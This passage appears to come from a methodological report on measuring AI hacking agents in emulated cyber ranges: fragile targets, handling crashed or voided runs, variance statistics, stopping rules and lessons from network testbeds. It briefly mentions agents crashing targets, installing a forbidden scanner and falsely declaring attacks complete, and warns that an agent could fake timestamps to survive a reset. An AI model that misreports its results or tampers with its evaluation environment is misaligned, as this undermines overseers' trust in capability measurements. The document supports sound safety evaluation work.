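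Agents can also fill disks with copied files and scan results, or lose a foothold by crashing the program that gave them access. Sometimes they tie up their own attack machine. The agent in the Windows study installed a vulnerability scanner whose database takes hours to download, which the researchers later forbade. Damage may also spread to the evaluator's own systems. In August 2025, AISI called this its primary current concern when isolating agents.

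### Telling real consequences from a fragile range

An attacker who crashes a company's server loses access to it, so the test should include that kind of damage unless the company's server would have survived the same action. An emulated web server might, for example, crash when a real one wouldn't, because the evaluator gave it only 512 MB of memory and an ordinary port scan used it up.

Fragile targets are easy to mistake for difficult ones. After Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its tasks, agents solved several that none had solved before. The largest gains came on tasks with outdated external software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty specifications.

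An evaluator can check for fragility by replaying the agent's last commands on fresh builds, perhaps ten times with the normal resources and ten times with far more memory, processor time and disk space. A single replay isn't enough, because some crashes depend on random memory addresses. Terminal-Bench sets its resource limits in a similar way, by running tasks with plenty to spare and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. If the crash disappears on the larger hosts, the target was probably short of resources. The damage may still be realistic, because the company's server may be just as small, so the evaluator has to check that server's specification. If the crash happens about as often on both, the fault is probably in the software, and a real server with the same version would probably crash too.

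It also matters whether the real service would restart. Docker leaves a crashed container stopped unless the evaluator sets a restart policy, and systemd restarts a failed service only if its configuration says so. One missing line of configuration can make a range less resilient than the company it copies. The company's own settings are the best guide, but staff also restart machines by hand. Someone would probably reboot a crashed payroll server within an hour on a weekday, but perhaps not at three in the morning. In *Cyber Range Evaluation*, simulated employees could switch machines on, and they kept undoing the defender's shutdowns. The study removed this ability, though it compared the behaviour to that of real staff with poor security training.

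A third check is to run the range for a day with only its simulated employees and an occasional port scan. Any service that fails is too fragile to use.

| Damage | Realistic if | A fault in the range if |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed service | The same version also crashes with the company's resources | The emulated host has less memory than the real one |
| Locked account | The lockout limit and unlocking time match the company's | The range has a stricter limit, or nobody ever unlocks accounts |
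| Full disk | The free space matches the company's | The disk is much smaller, or one full container stops the whole server |
| Lost foothold | The agent's connection depended on a service that it crashed | The virtual network dropped the connection |
| Broken domain | The exploit does the same to a real controller | The controller was already faulty after a reset |

A defender's response can look like damage in the logs. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an AI defender changed all the domain passwords during a run. An attacker in a real company would face the same problem, so a run like this should continue.

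### Continue, restart, restore or void

| Choice | Realism | Comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | High if the real service would stay down | Good if the same rule applies to every run |
| Restart the service automatically | High if the company does the same | Good if the delay is fixed |
| Restore one host from a snapshot | Usually low, because it removes the agent's progress along with the damage | Poor, because the loss depends on when the crash happened |
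| Void the run | Keeps unrealistic damage out of the score | Poor if some models cause more crashes than others |

How an evaluator handles crashed targets can affect scores more than the difference between two models. Suppose an exploit takes over a service 30% of the time and otherwise crashes it, and there is no other way in. If the service stays down after a crash, agents succeed in 30% of runs. If it restarts and agents have time for five attempts, they succeed in about 83% of runs (1 − 0.7⁵). If the evaluator discards and repeats every run with a crash, only successful runs remain, so the score is 100%.

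The range should therefore recover the way the company would, with the same delay in every run. If nobody knows what the company would do, the evaluator can test both a restart and a permanent failure and report the results separately.

Restoring a host partway through an attempt is the hardest choice to defend. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026) describes three attempts by Claude Opus 5 on a long practice target. In one, the target crashed and the team resumed on a fresh copy, but the rollback removed an exploitation task that the agent had already selected. None of the three gained a foothold, so the rollback may have made no difference. The team reported all three as observations rather than measurements, which seems right.

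An evaluator who restores a host should run the scoring program first, because the restore could delete the marker file that proves the agent took over the machine.

When the range is at fault, the evaluator should usually void the run. The evaluator should then repair the fault and repeat every model's runs, because a repair partway through testing would give later models an easier range. Unscored pilot runs can find many of these faults earlier and with fewer resources.

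### How dropping runs biases the score

Suppose an agent makes 12 runs. Six succeed, three fail, and the evaluator voids three after the target crashes. The agent's success rate is 67% over the nine completed runs. Over all 12, it would be 50% if the three voided runs had all failed and 75% if they had all succeeded. The crashes alone create this 25-point range, before accounting for random variation.

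The 67% figure is a fair estimate only if crashes are unrelated to how a run would have ended, which is unlikely when the agent causes them. An agent that has run out of good ideas may try riskier exploits. If that explains most of the crashes, most of the void runs would have failed, like most of the crashed tasks in Anthropic's coding tests, and the true rate is closer to 50%. But a crash can also come from an exploit that nearly worked. If most of them do, the true rate may be closer to 75%.

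This can change which model looks better. Suppose a more careful model succeeds in 7 of 12 runs (58%) and never crashes anything. It scores below the first model's 67% if only completed runs count, but it could be ahead or behind if all runs count.

Repeating the void runs hides this bias without removing it. If the three replacements produce two successes and a failure, the table shows 8 of 12, still 67%, and readers can no longer see that three runs were void. Repeats are fine after a power cut or other events unrelated to the agent. *ProtoArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in how software components communicate, repeats attempts affected by tool errors, environment failures or incomplete evidence. That policy works well for tool errors, but less well for environment failures that the agent caused.

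Counting every problem as a failure is misleading too. The security vendor Penetrify found CVE-Bench runs in which the grading program had crashed. The harness recorded these runs as failed attacks, even though the agent had reported critical flaws on several of the targets. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Security* that when the scorer cannot evaluate an outcome, recording it as a failed attack biases every figure calculated from it.

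### A rule to fix before testing begins

The rule needs to cover health checks, the reasons for ending a run, and what the evaluator will publish.

*ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents harm programs that are already using a resource the agents need. It counts a run as valid only if the environment starts, the existing program passes its first health check, the record is complete, the graders finish and the isolation checks pass. A range also needs checks during the run, because most of the damage happens after startup. A monitoring program can test each service every minute and, when one fails, save the host's logs and memory use, which the evaluator will need to replay the crash.

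Health checks can miss a component that is running but doing nothing useful. In the *Cyber Range Evaluation* study, the automated attacker malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers thought their defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. From then on, they began each day with a round in which the attacker faced no defender. An evaluator testing AI attackers can do a similar daily check by running the scripted solver on a spare build.

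AgentCyberRange shows how to record the reasons for ending a run. As Liu and colleagues explain, it stores a final status for each run, such as successful completion, timeout, authentication failure or a used-up step budget. It keeps this with the transcript and the verifier's output, and researchers can filter the runs by status. However, these categories don't identify a target that the agent has crashed. An agent that destroys its only way in after ten minutes and keeps trying for two hours would probably go down as a timeout. More specific codes would avoid this:

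| Reason for ending | How to count the run |
|---|---|
| The agent reached the objective | Success |
| The agent gave up or used up its time or steps | Failure |
| The agent refused to continue | Failure, with the number of refusals listed separately |
| The agent broke a target that would also have broken in the real network, and found no other route | Failure |
| The agent broke a target because the range was fragile | Void, and included in the lower and upper limits |
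| The infrastructure failed for an unrelated reason | Void, then repeated |
| The scoring program failed | Scored again from saved evidence, or void if that is impossible |

Lovelace and colleagues exclude refusals and runs that reach a limit while the agent is still making progress, because they want to measure reasoning alone, whereas *RangeFactory* counts both as failures. Excluding refusals makes some sense, since an attacker might get a version of the model that refuses less. Excluding runs that reach a limit is harder to justify in a range, because it could remove a slow agent's worst runs from the score. It also requires judging what counts as progress. In the three attempts on the long target, the agent kept recording new evidence until it reached its limit on decisions, yet Lovelace and colleagues describe the attempts as stalled.

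Someone who doesn't know which model produced the run should assign the code. The evaluator should then publish every void run with its model, code, time of failure, last commands and progress up to that point. The evaluator should also report the lower and upper limits next to the main score.

Papers need to report how many runs they excluded from each condition, not just the total. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The same note appears with the results without hints (24 runs per model) and the combined results for all three hint levels (72 runs per model), so the exclusions could be half of the runs without hints or a sixth of all runs. If they are half of the runs without hints, and each run carries equal weight, the model's reported success rate of 15% could have been anywhere from about 8% to 58% with those runs included.

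## Planning repeated runs and separating environment variance from model variance

Even when every run is valid, the same agent can take over a network on one attempt and make no progress on the next. Evaluators need to know how many runs to make and how much of the difference between runs comes from the range rather than the model.

### How much results vary between identical runs

Studies of AI attackers typically run each model one to ten times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each. The target was a single virtual machine, which is much simpler than a range. It had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that gave anyone a list of credentials. The prompt named suitable tools and suggested an order of attack. A run was a full success if the agent exploited all three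 services within 25 turns.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | How the other runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 gave up within three turns, 7 ran out of turns |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 39 hit overload errors at the model provider |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 ran out of turns, 21 declared the attack complete too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 52 declared the attack complete too soon, 20 gave up within three turns, 3 ran out of turns |

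These models are far behind the current best, so their success rates are out of date, but the spread is still informative. At GPT-4o-mini's rate, a study with three runs would have about a one in four chance of reporting 0% or 100%. Gemini's eight early exits all happened because the target ignored pings and a port scanner reported that it seemed to be down. Gemini got past this obstacle in the other 92 runs.

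An evaluator can easily mistake an infrastructure problem for a property of the model, as happened with Claude. An early draft of the paper reported that Claude refused to continue in 42% of runs. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 "refusals" were the same overload message from Anthropic's servers, which arrived in about half a second. Claude's success rate on the web shop fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the second 50 as the overload got worse.

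Erdem still treats Claude's 61% as an unbiased estimate for comparing models. This is hard to defend because the figure counts the 39 interrupted runs as failures, and the other 61 runs were all full successes. If the interrupted runs are void, Claude's rate could be anywhere from 61% to 100%, and we can't tell from the study whether Claude or Gemini was better.

The study also can't measure environment variance properly. Claude and Qwen attacked one build, while Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another, so a difference between Claude and Gemini could come partly from the builds. Because each model attacked only one build, more runs on the same builds would not have shown how much builds differ. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 by mistake, while the others ran at 0.3. The attack tool kept its cache between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs could reuse earlier results, although Erdem estimates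 that this saved only 5 to 30 seconds.

AgentCyberRange has fewer repeats but much more realistic targets. In its post-exploitation tests, GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 31.7% of the targets over three attempts. The figure rises to 43.9% if a target counts as compromised when any attempt succeeded. In separate web application tests, GPT-5.5 found 31 of 110 flaws at least once, and Liu and colleagues report that it found 17 of these in two or more attempts. Together with the average success rate of 16.1%, this implies that it found only five flaws in all three attempts.

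Single attempts also ranked the models differently from averages. On the post-exploitation tests, Qwen-3.7-Max beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 19.5% to 12.2% on a single attempt, but Opus led by 15.0% to 13.0% on the average of three. Each attempt had its own build, so these figures mix environment variance with model variance.

Results can vary a lot between runs even without a network. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a researcher who gave OpenAI's o3 model the same prompt and piece of Linux code 100 times. The model found a serious flaw in eight of those runs.

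### Why a low temperature doesn't make runs identical

An attack involves so many choices that small differences add up even at a low temperature. In 100 runs at a temperature of 0.3, GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of Erdem's attack in 98 different sequences.

Noumi and colleagues give an upper limit on how often two runs can match. Suppose each run has L decisions, and κ (kappa) is the highest probability that any one decision comes out the same in both runs. The runs then agree on every decision with probability at most κ^L, which is about 5% for κ = 0.99 and L = 300. A κ of 0.99 is high, because it means choosing one particular option at a decision about 99.5% of the time.

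Noumi and colleagues argue that removing decisions helps far more than lowering the temperature. The formula doesn't really support this, because κ^L depends mainly on the product L(1 − κ). Halving the number of decisions to 150 raises the limit to 22%, and so does halving the chance of disagreement, 1 − κ, to 0.005.

A better argument for removing decisions is that a scripted step is the same every time, whereas even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Providers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. The range also returns slightly different text each time, such as new timestamps and process numbers, so the model's input soon differs between runs. Scripting the decisions makes sense for a security scanner, which is what Noumi and colleagues built, but it would defeat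 the purpose of a hacking test, which is supposed to measure those decisions.

Runs don't need to match to give useful results. All 56 of GPT-4o-mini's full successes followed different sequences. It's therefore better to choose the temperature a real attacker would probably use and to measure the success rate over many runs.

### Three ways to separate the sources of variance

Let Y be the result of a run, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let B be the build. The law of total variance splits the variance of Y into two parts:

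Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | B)] + Var(E[Y | B])

The within-build part of the variance is the average variance among runs on the same build, and the between-build part is the variance of the builds' success rates. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on half of the builds and 50% on the other half. A result scored 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the within-build part is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. Both success rates are 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, so the between-build part is 0.2² = 0.04. The two parts add up to 0.21, which matches p(1 − p) for the average success rate, 0.7 × 0.3.

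If the evaluator assigns runs to builds at random, the variance between builds reflects differences in the environment. The variance within a build comes from both the model and the environment, since a backup job, for example, may start at a different point in each run. Evaluators can use three designs to separate these sources.

A scripted solver makes no random choices, so if it is run repeatedly, any variation in its results comes from the environment. These runs are inexpensive, but it takes many of them to rule out occasional faults. If the solver succeeds 50 times out of 50, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Recording how long each step takes can reveal problems sooner. Because the solver follows only one route, it may miss faults elsewhere. It also runs at machine speed, so it may miss a login session that expires while a model is thinking. Adding pauses as long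 as a typical agent's helps catch such timeouts.

Running the agent several times on each of several builds covers the routes that agents actually take, and it estimates both the variance between builds and the variance between runs on the same build. It is also the most expensive design, and it can't separate model variance from the effects of environment events that differ between runs on the same build.

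To keep the model's choices fixed, the harness can replay the commands from an earlier run on fresh builds, with the same delays. This works until a command depends on something that has changed, such as a random login token. Evaluators can also replay the first half of a run and then let the live model continue from that point several times to see how much the later part of the attack varies.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) did something similar to check an AI judge that scores agents on everyday software tasks. They had the judge score fixed transcripts repeatedly, and separately repeated the full agent runs. The standard deviation of the average score was below 1.3% in both cases. This is reassuring for an average over 258 tasks, but scores on individual tasks could still be unreliable. If one task in six were a coin flip and the rest never changed, the standard deviation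 would also be about 1.3%. A range usually has far fewer tasks to average over.

### A worked example with five builds

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent eight times on each of five builds. The agent succeeds 7, 6, 2, 7 and 6 times, which is 28 successes in 40 runs, or 70%. A standard analysis of variance shows how much the builds matter:

1. The success rates are 0.875, 0.75, 0.25, 0.875 and 0.75. Their squared distances from 0.7 add up to 0.269. Multiplying by the eight runs per build and dividing by four (the number of builds minus one) gives a between-build mean square of 0.54.
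2. A build with s successes contributes s(8 − s) / 8 to the variation within builds. The five contributions add up to 6.25. Dividing by 35 (40 runs minus five builds) gives a within-build mean square of 0.18.
3. The between-build figure includes some variation that would occur even if all the builds were identical. Subtracting the within-build figure and dividing by eight gives a build variance of (0.54 − 0.18) / 8 = 0.045.
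4. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from builds: 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.18) = 0.20.
5. The design effect, which measures how much information the evaluator loses by repeating runs on the same builds, is 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.4. The 40 runs therefore carry about as much information as 40 / 2.4, or 17, independent runs.

If the builds were identical, a spread this large would occur only about 3% or 4% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of a difference, but almost all of it comes from the third build. The evaluator should run the scripted solver on that build and compare its files and settings with those of the others. If the build fails a check that the evaluator set in advance, all eight of its runs are void. Dropping it just because its score is low would raise the success rate to 81% without justification.

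Five builds are also too few to estimate the intraclass correlation well. A rough 95% interval for it runs from 0 to about 0.75, so the true loss of information could be negligible or much larger than calculated.

### Putting an interval around a success rate

The usual margin-of-error formula for a percentage works badly with few runs. If an agent fails all ten runs, the formula gives a success rate of 0% ± 0%, but ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

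An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a result at least this bad would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Successes | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
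| 12 of 17 | 71% | 44% to 90% |
| 28 of 40 | 70% | 53% to 83% |

The second and third rows are the two Claude Mythos Preview results on The Last Ones, and their intervals overlap widely.

The last row would apply to the five-build example if all 40 runs were independent. They carry only as much information as about 17 independent runs, so the row above gives a more realistic interval. Even that interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the design effect as known. Treating each build's success rate as a single observation instead gives an interval from 38% to 100%. This interval is so wide because five builds can show little about all the other builds that the same recipe might produce.

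Software can do these calculations, but it isn't always well tested for repeated runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents the evalstats package but acknowledges that it doesn't report validation of the package's methods for multiple runs. Any such tool is worth trying on simulated results with a known success rate before using it on real ones.

### Average success or best of several attempts

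The average success rate estimates the chance that one attempt works. The best-of-k rate, often written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If attempts are independent and all have the same success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, an agent with p = 0.3 has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

This formula doesn't work for an average over targets of different difficulty. GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7% in AgentCyberRange, so the formula would predict 68% for three attempts, but the actual figure was 43.9%. Extra attempts helped less because the agent tended to succeed on the same targets each time.

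Best-of-k can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen-3.7-Max averaged between 11.4% and 13.0% on the post-exploitation tests, but all three scored 19.5% when a success on any attempt counted. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that the measure often gives unstable rankings when there are few trials. They recommend estimating each model's underlying success rate with an interval instead.

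Evaluators who need a best-of-k figure can estimate it more reliably by making more than k runs. With c successes in n runs, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Three successes in ten runs give a best-of-three estimate of 1 − 35/120, or 71%.

Whether best-of-k is realistic depends on what an attacker can do after failing. Someone attacking thousands of companies may need only one success, but an attacker who wants a particular company usually can't start again from a clean network, because the first attempt may have crashed a server or alerted the staff.

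Repeated attempts on the same company face the same weaknesses each time, while a benchmark may give each attempt a new build. In the five-build example, three attempts on three randomly chosen builds would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). If all three attempts use the same build, the chance is about 91%, assuming the observed success rates are the true ones. The average success rate should therefore be the main result, with best-of-k reported alongside it if the attacker could retry.

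### Hierarchical models

The analysis of variance gets awkward when there are several AI models, different numbers of runs per build and more than one range. A hierarchical statistical model can handle all of these together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's framework and software for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations.

For a cyber range, a simple version would be:

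log(p / (1 − p)) = a + (effect of the AI model) + (effect of the build)

Here p is the chance of success and a is a baseline. The left side converts p into a number with no upper or lower limit, so adding the effects can never produce a success rate above 100%. The build effects come from a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates its width from the data, and a wider curve means that builds differ more.

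The main benefit is partial pooling, where the estimate for each build also draws on results from the others. In the example, only 25% of runs on the third build succeeded, but eight runs are weak evidence. A simple version of partial pooling raises that build's estimated success rate to about 40%, closer to the overall 70%. With 100 runs on that build, the estimate would move much less.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values seem plausible beforehand. It produces a range of probable values, called a credible interval, and can also give the probability that an agent's success rate exceeds a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% safety threshold, where it would make little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous.

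They recommend the method even for fewer than 20 data points, and some evidence supports this. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore the structure of the data give biased estimates. On an agent benchmark, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results.

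But these statistical models depend on more assumptions than simpler methods do. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues warn in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that some common ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty. According to CAISI's summary of the paper, a well-specified model gives similar scores to simpler methods and estimates uncertainty more efficiently, and evaluators can check some of its extra assumptions.

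With only three to five builds, the prior can strongly affect the estimated build variance, so evaluators should try several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusion changes. A hierarchical model also can't correct for a poor design. In Erdem's study, no statistical method could reliably separate the difference between Claude and Gemini from the difference between their builds.

### Choosing the number of builds and runs

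With a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more builds gives a more precise estimate of the success rate. The table assumes 40 runs in total and uses the variances from the worked example. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one.

| Builds | Runs on each | Standard error | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 22.2 points | 5 |
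| 5 | 8 | 11.6 points | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.5 points | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 8.2 points | 33 |
| 40 | 1 | 7.5 points | 40 |

More runs on the same five builds wouldn't help much. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 9.5 points, the same as for ten builds with four runs each.

If each build has a significant cost, the most efficient number of runs per build is approximately the square root of:

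(cost of a build / cost of a run) × (within-build variance / build variance)

In the example, the second ratio is about four. The evaluator should therefore make two runs on each build if a build costs as much as a run, and four if it costs four times as much. The median run for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy cost $429. At that price, if each build costs $100 to prepare and check, the formula gives about one run per build.

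With only one run per build, the evaluator can't tell variance between builds from variance within a build. A sensible plan is to start with a pilot of about ten builds, with three agent runs and several solver runs on each. If the builds are similar, the main test can use one run per build. If they aren't, it is better to look for the cause before doing more runs.

To find out whether the build recipe gives consistent results, the evaluator needs several complete rebuilds, with some clones of each. Forty clones of one disk image all share any mistake in that image, so they show only how much clones vary.

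To compare two AI models, evaluators should run both on the same builds, resetting between runs and randomizing the order. Differences between builds then largely cancel out. With the variances above and 40 runs per model, the standard error of the difference between the models is about 9 points if they share five builds and 16 points if each has its own five. Build differences don't cancel completely, because a fault in one service hurts only a model that tries to attack it.

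The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs per model and target, which is enough to detect only large differences, and closer to 100 for medium ones. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 70% needs about 93 independent runs of each model. At $429 a run, testing both models would cost about $80,000. If the budget allows only ten runs of each, the evaluator can report what the agents did and give an interval for each success rate, but shouldn't rank the models unless the gap is very large.

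### Stopping early without distorting the result

Stopping an evaluation when the results look convincing can bias the measured success rate. If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs and the evaluator stops at the first success, the reported rate will average about 40%, because a success on the first run counts as 100%.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. An evaluator who runs an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Georgiev (2024), in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation*, describes the same mistake in website testing, where people checked results every hour or day with statistics designed for a fixed number of observations.

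AISI's optstop package stops an evaluation when more data would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes two rules, which end the evaluation when the credible interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither condition is met, the evaluation continues to its full planned size. The package requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result of a safety test.

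In AISI's tests, the optstop package saved between 57% and 97% of planned trials without affecting the score estimates. *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch's paper behind the package, gives these figures for an evaluation of 2,000 trials, with 200 questions repeated ten times each. Savings on ranges would probably be much smaller. AISI acknowledges that leaner designs may save fewer trials, though each one saved is worth more when runs are long. At $429 a run, skipping ten runs would save over $4,000.

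On a range, the precision rule can stop testing too soon. If the first 12 runs all use the same build, the interval may look stable even though the next build would give a very different result. A credible interval for a success rate is also narrowest when an agent has succeeded or failed almost every time, so a chance streak of either can trigger the rule. Evaluators can reduce both risks by mixing the builds in random order and setting a minimum, such as two runs on each of eight builds, before any stopping rule applies.

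AISI suggests trying optstop on a completed evaluation first, then in a shadow mode that records when it would have stopped but lets every run continue. An evaluator with a new range can do this with the pilot results, and switch on live stopping only if the shortened tests lead to the same conclusions as the full ones.

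## What Emulab, DETERLab and their successors learned about repeatable experiments

An evaluator who plans 40 runs must be able to set up the same network 40 times. Network researchers have worked on this problem since about 2000, when they began sharing testbeds, which are pools of machines that people borrow for experiments. The software they tested mostly followed fixed rules, so when two runs differed, they could usually look for the cause in the machines or the network.

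### Emulab's borrowed machines and topology files

Emulab started at the University of Utah as a cluster of ordinary PCs that researchers elsewhere could use over the internet. When White, Lepreau and colleagues described it in *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (2002), its software had been renamed Netbed and ran 168 PCs in Utah and 50 in Kentucky. Users got whole physical machines with administrator rights and could replace the operating system.

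To request a network, a user wrote a short file listing the machines, the links between them, and the speed and delay of each link. Emulab's software then did the rest:

1. It picked free PCs, keeping closely connected ones on the same switch where possible so that the links between switches didn't become a bottleneck.
2. It configured the switches to give the experiment a private network.
3. It put an extra PC in the middle of each link that was meant to be slow or unreliable, to delay or drop packets.
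4. It restarted the machines and set their names, addresses and user accounts.

White and colleagues asked a student with a lot of Linux experience to set up a six-machine network by hand. The student took 3.25 hours, even after rehearsing, while Emulab did the same job in under three minutes.

The team also checked how accurate the emulated links were. On a link with a delay of 5 milliseconds each way, a large packet took 11.2 milliseconds to go there and back instead of 10, because the extra PC added some delay. Subtracting that overhead brought the error below 0.4%. In another test, five copies of a program based on the game DOOM played each other over the real internet and then over an emulated copy of the same links. The game ran at nearly the same speed on both, but on the slower links the emulated version resent more packets (a median of 2.8 against 1.7). Sandia's comparison of virtual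 and physical machines similarly found a match on the main measure but a difference in the underlying behavior.

### What swapping saved and what it lost

Emulab could swap out an idle experiment, keeping the network's description in a database and giving the PCs to someone else. Swapping it back in rebuilt the network with the same names and addresses, often on different PCs of the same type. White and colleagues estimated from a year of logs that without this sharing, Utah would have needed 1,064 PCs instead of 168.

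Swapping depended on cleaning disks quickly. Emulab's first disk loader took 29 minutes per image. Its replacement took 88 seconds for one PC and could load 80 at once in under two minutes. The team had considered comparing files and replacing only the changed ones, but rejected this partly because a user can fake a file's timestamp, which could let a tampered file survive into the next experiment. An AI agent with administrator rights could also fake timestamps, so a range reset shouldn't rely on them.

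As a shortcut, Emulab let a PC go straight to another experiment in the same project without being reloaded. This was reasonable for colleagues who trusted each other, but all the runs in an AI evaluation would probably belong to one project, so an agent could find whatever the previous one had left on the PC.

The larger problem was that the database left out the state of the machines and the commands that had produced it. Swapping out an experiment discarded everything in memory, along with any disk changes the user had not saved as an image. From 2009, Emulab could checkpoint a running network, but neither a checkpoint nor a disk image shows how the machines got into that state. A user who had spent a week installing software and adjusting settings could restore the right network and files but have no record of which commands had produced the published graph.

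In 2007, Eide and colleagues on the Emulab team built an experimentation workbench to make research replayable, so that people could rerun an experiment, unchanged or modified, and compare the new results with the old. That requires recording the steps and data as well as the network.

### DETERLab and the experiments nobody reused

DETERLab applied Emulab's approach to security research. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran it for about 20 years. Its users worked with live attacks and malicious software, so DETERLab kept their experiments on isolated networks that users reached through a gateway machine. Its tools let researchers script events across many machines. A researcher could, for example, start some ordinary traffic, launch a flood of packets a minute later, and stop both after ten minutes, with the same timing in every run.

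Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), in *SPHERE*, count 389 research teams and more than 20,000 students among DETERLab's users. Despite this heavy use, there was little reuse of experiments. Mirkovic, Bartlett and Blythe (2018), in *DEW*, wrote that testbed experiments were still often improvised, manual and hard to repeat. They belonged to the institute that ran DETERLab, so they had little reason to exaggerate these problems. They mainly blamed the lack of a standard way to record an experiment's behaviour, since existing descriptions mostly covered its topology.

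Their proposal, DEW, describes what should happen during an experiment and specifies only what the network needs for that to happen. Software can then generate a suitable topology and scripts. For the accountancy firm in the earlier example, a topology file would list 20 hosts and three subnets. A description of behaviour would add that a backup starts at 1 a.m. and leaves an administrator's credentials in memory for 12 minutes, and an agent's success could depend entirely on that behaviour.

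Users described the same gap. In *User Experiences on Network Testbeds*, Mirkovic and Pusey (2021) interviewed 13 students and received 69 responses to an online survey, about three-quarters of them from DETERLab users. Almost all the students had trouble with losing their work when they gave the machines back. Some wrote down every command, some wrote scripts to restore their settings, and some forced themselves to finish the assignment in one sitting. Survey respondents soon got over beginners' problems, but even long-standing users struggled to design experiments, monitor them and work out why they had failed. The respondents were volunteers and probably made up less than 1% of testbed users. Because the survey didn't reach people who had given up, it may understate the difficulties.

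Course exercises were probably the easiest experiments to reuse, because a teacher has to write down the steps for a whole class. But the published totals are of users and classes, so they don't show how often teachers reused each other's exercises.

### Reproducing published results with Mininet-HiFi

A shared testbed helps only people who can get access to it. Mininet, a network emulator, runs a whole network on one computer, with a container for each host, so another researcher can repeat an experiment on a laptop or a rented server. In *Reproducible Network Experiments Using Container-Based Emulation* (2012), Handigol, Heller and colleagues wanted papers to be "runnable", so that a reader could click to regenerate the results.

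The doubt was about performance, because all the emulated hosts and switches share one computer's processor. If the processor falls behind, packets leave late and the delay looks like network congestion. Handigol and colleagues built Mininet-HiFi, a version that limits each host's share of the processor and monitors whether events happen on time. For example, a 1,500-byte packet takes 0.12 milliseconds to send at 100 megabits per second, so packets on a fully used link should leave that far apart. If the gaps are often much longer, the computer was overloaded and the result is unreliable, even if it matches the original paper.

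The team used Mininet-HiFi to reproduce key results from several published experiments, including one on how much memory routers need to hold waiting packets. Then 37 students in a Stanford graduate class used it to replicate 18 published results they had chosen themselves. The Open Networking Foundation, an industry body, later reported that more than 80 results had been reproduced with Mininet.

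This is a far better record of reuse than DETERLab's builders described. Likely reasons are that the software was free, each experiment fitted on one computer, and reproducing a result was the assignment. But the figure of 80 leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't give a success rate. Students who choose their own papers also tend to pick ones that suit the tool. Mininet suits a study of how traffic shares a link, but an attack on a Windows domain wouldn't work in its Linux containers.

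### How much identical servers differ

Emulab's swapping relied on PCs of the same type being interchangeable. Researchers from Utah and the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested this assumption on CloudLab, a later testbed for cloud computing research. *Taming Performance Variability* (Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues, 2018) reports nearly 900,000 measurements of memory, disk and network performance, collected from 835 servers over ten months. Results varied between runs on the same server and between servers with supposedly identical parts. *On studying CPU performance of cloudlab hardware* (Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues, 2019) adds over 1.3 million processor measurements from nearly 1,800 servers and describes both kinds of variation as common.

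This affects how many repetitions an experiment needs. The usual formula for estimating an average to within a fraction r, with 95% confidence, is:

n ≈ (1.96 × v / r)²

Here v is the standard deviation of run times divided by their average. If v is 2% and the researcher wants the average to within 1%, about 15 runs are enough. If v is 10%, it takes about 384. Five times the variation requires 25 times as many runs, so researchers have to measure how much the machines vary before they can choose a sensible number.

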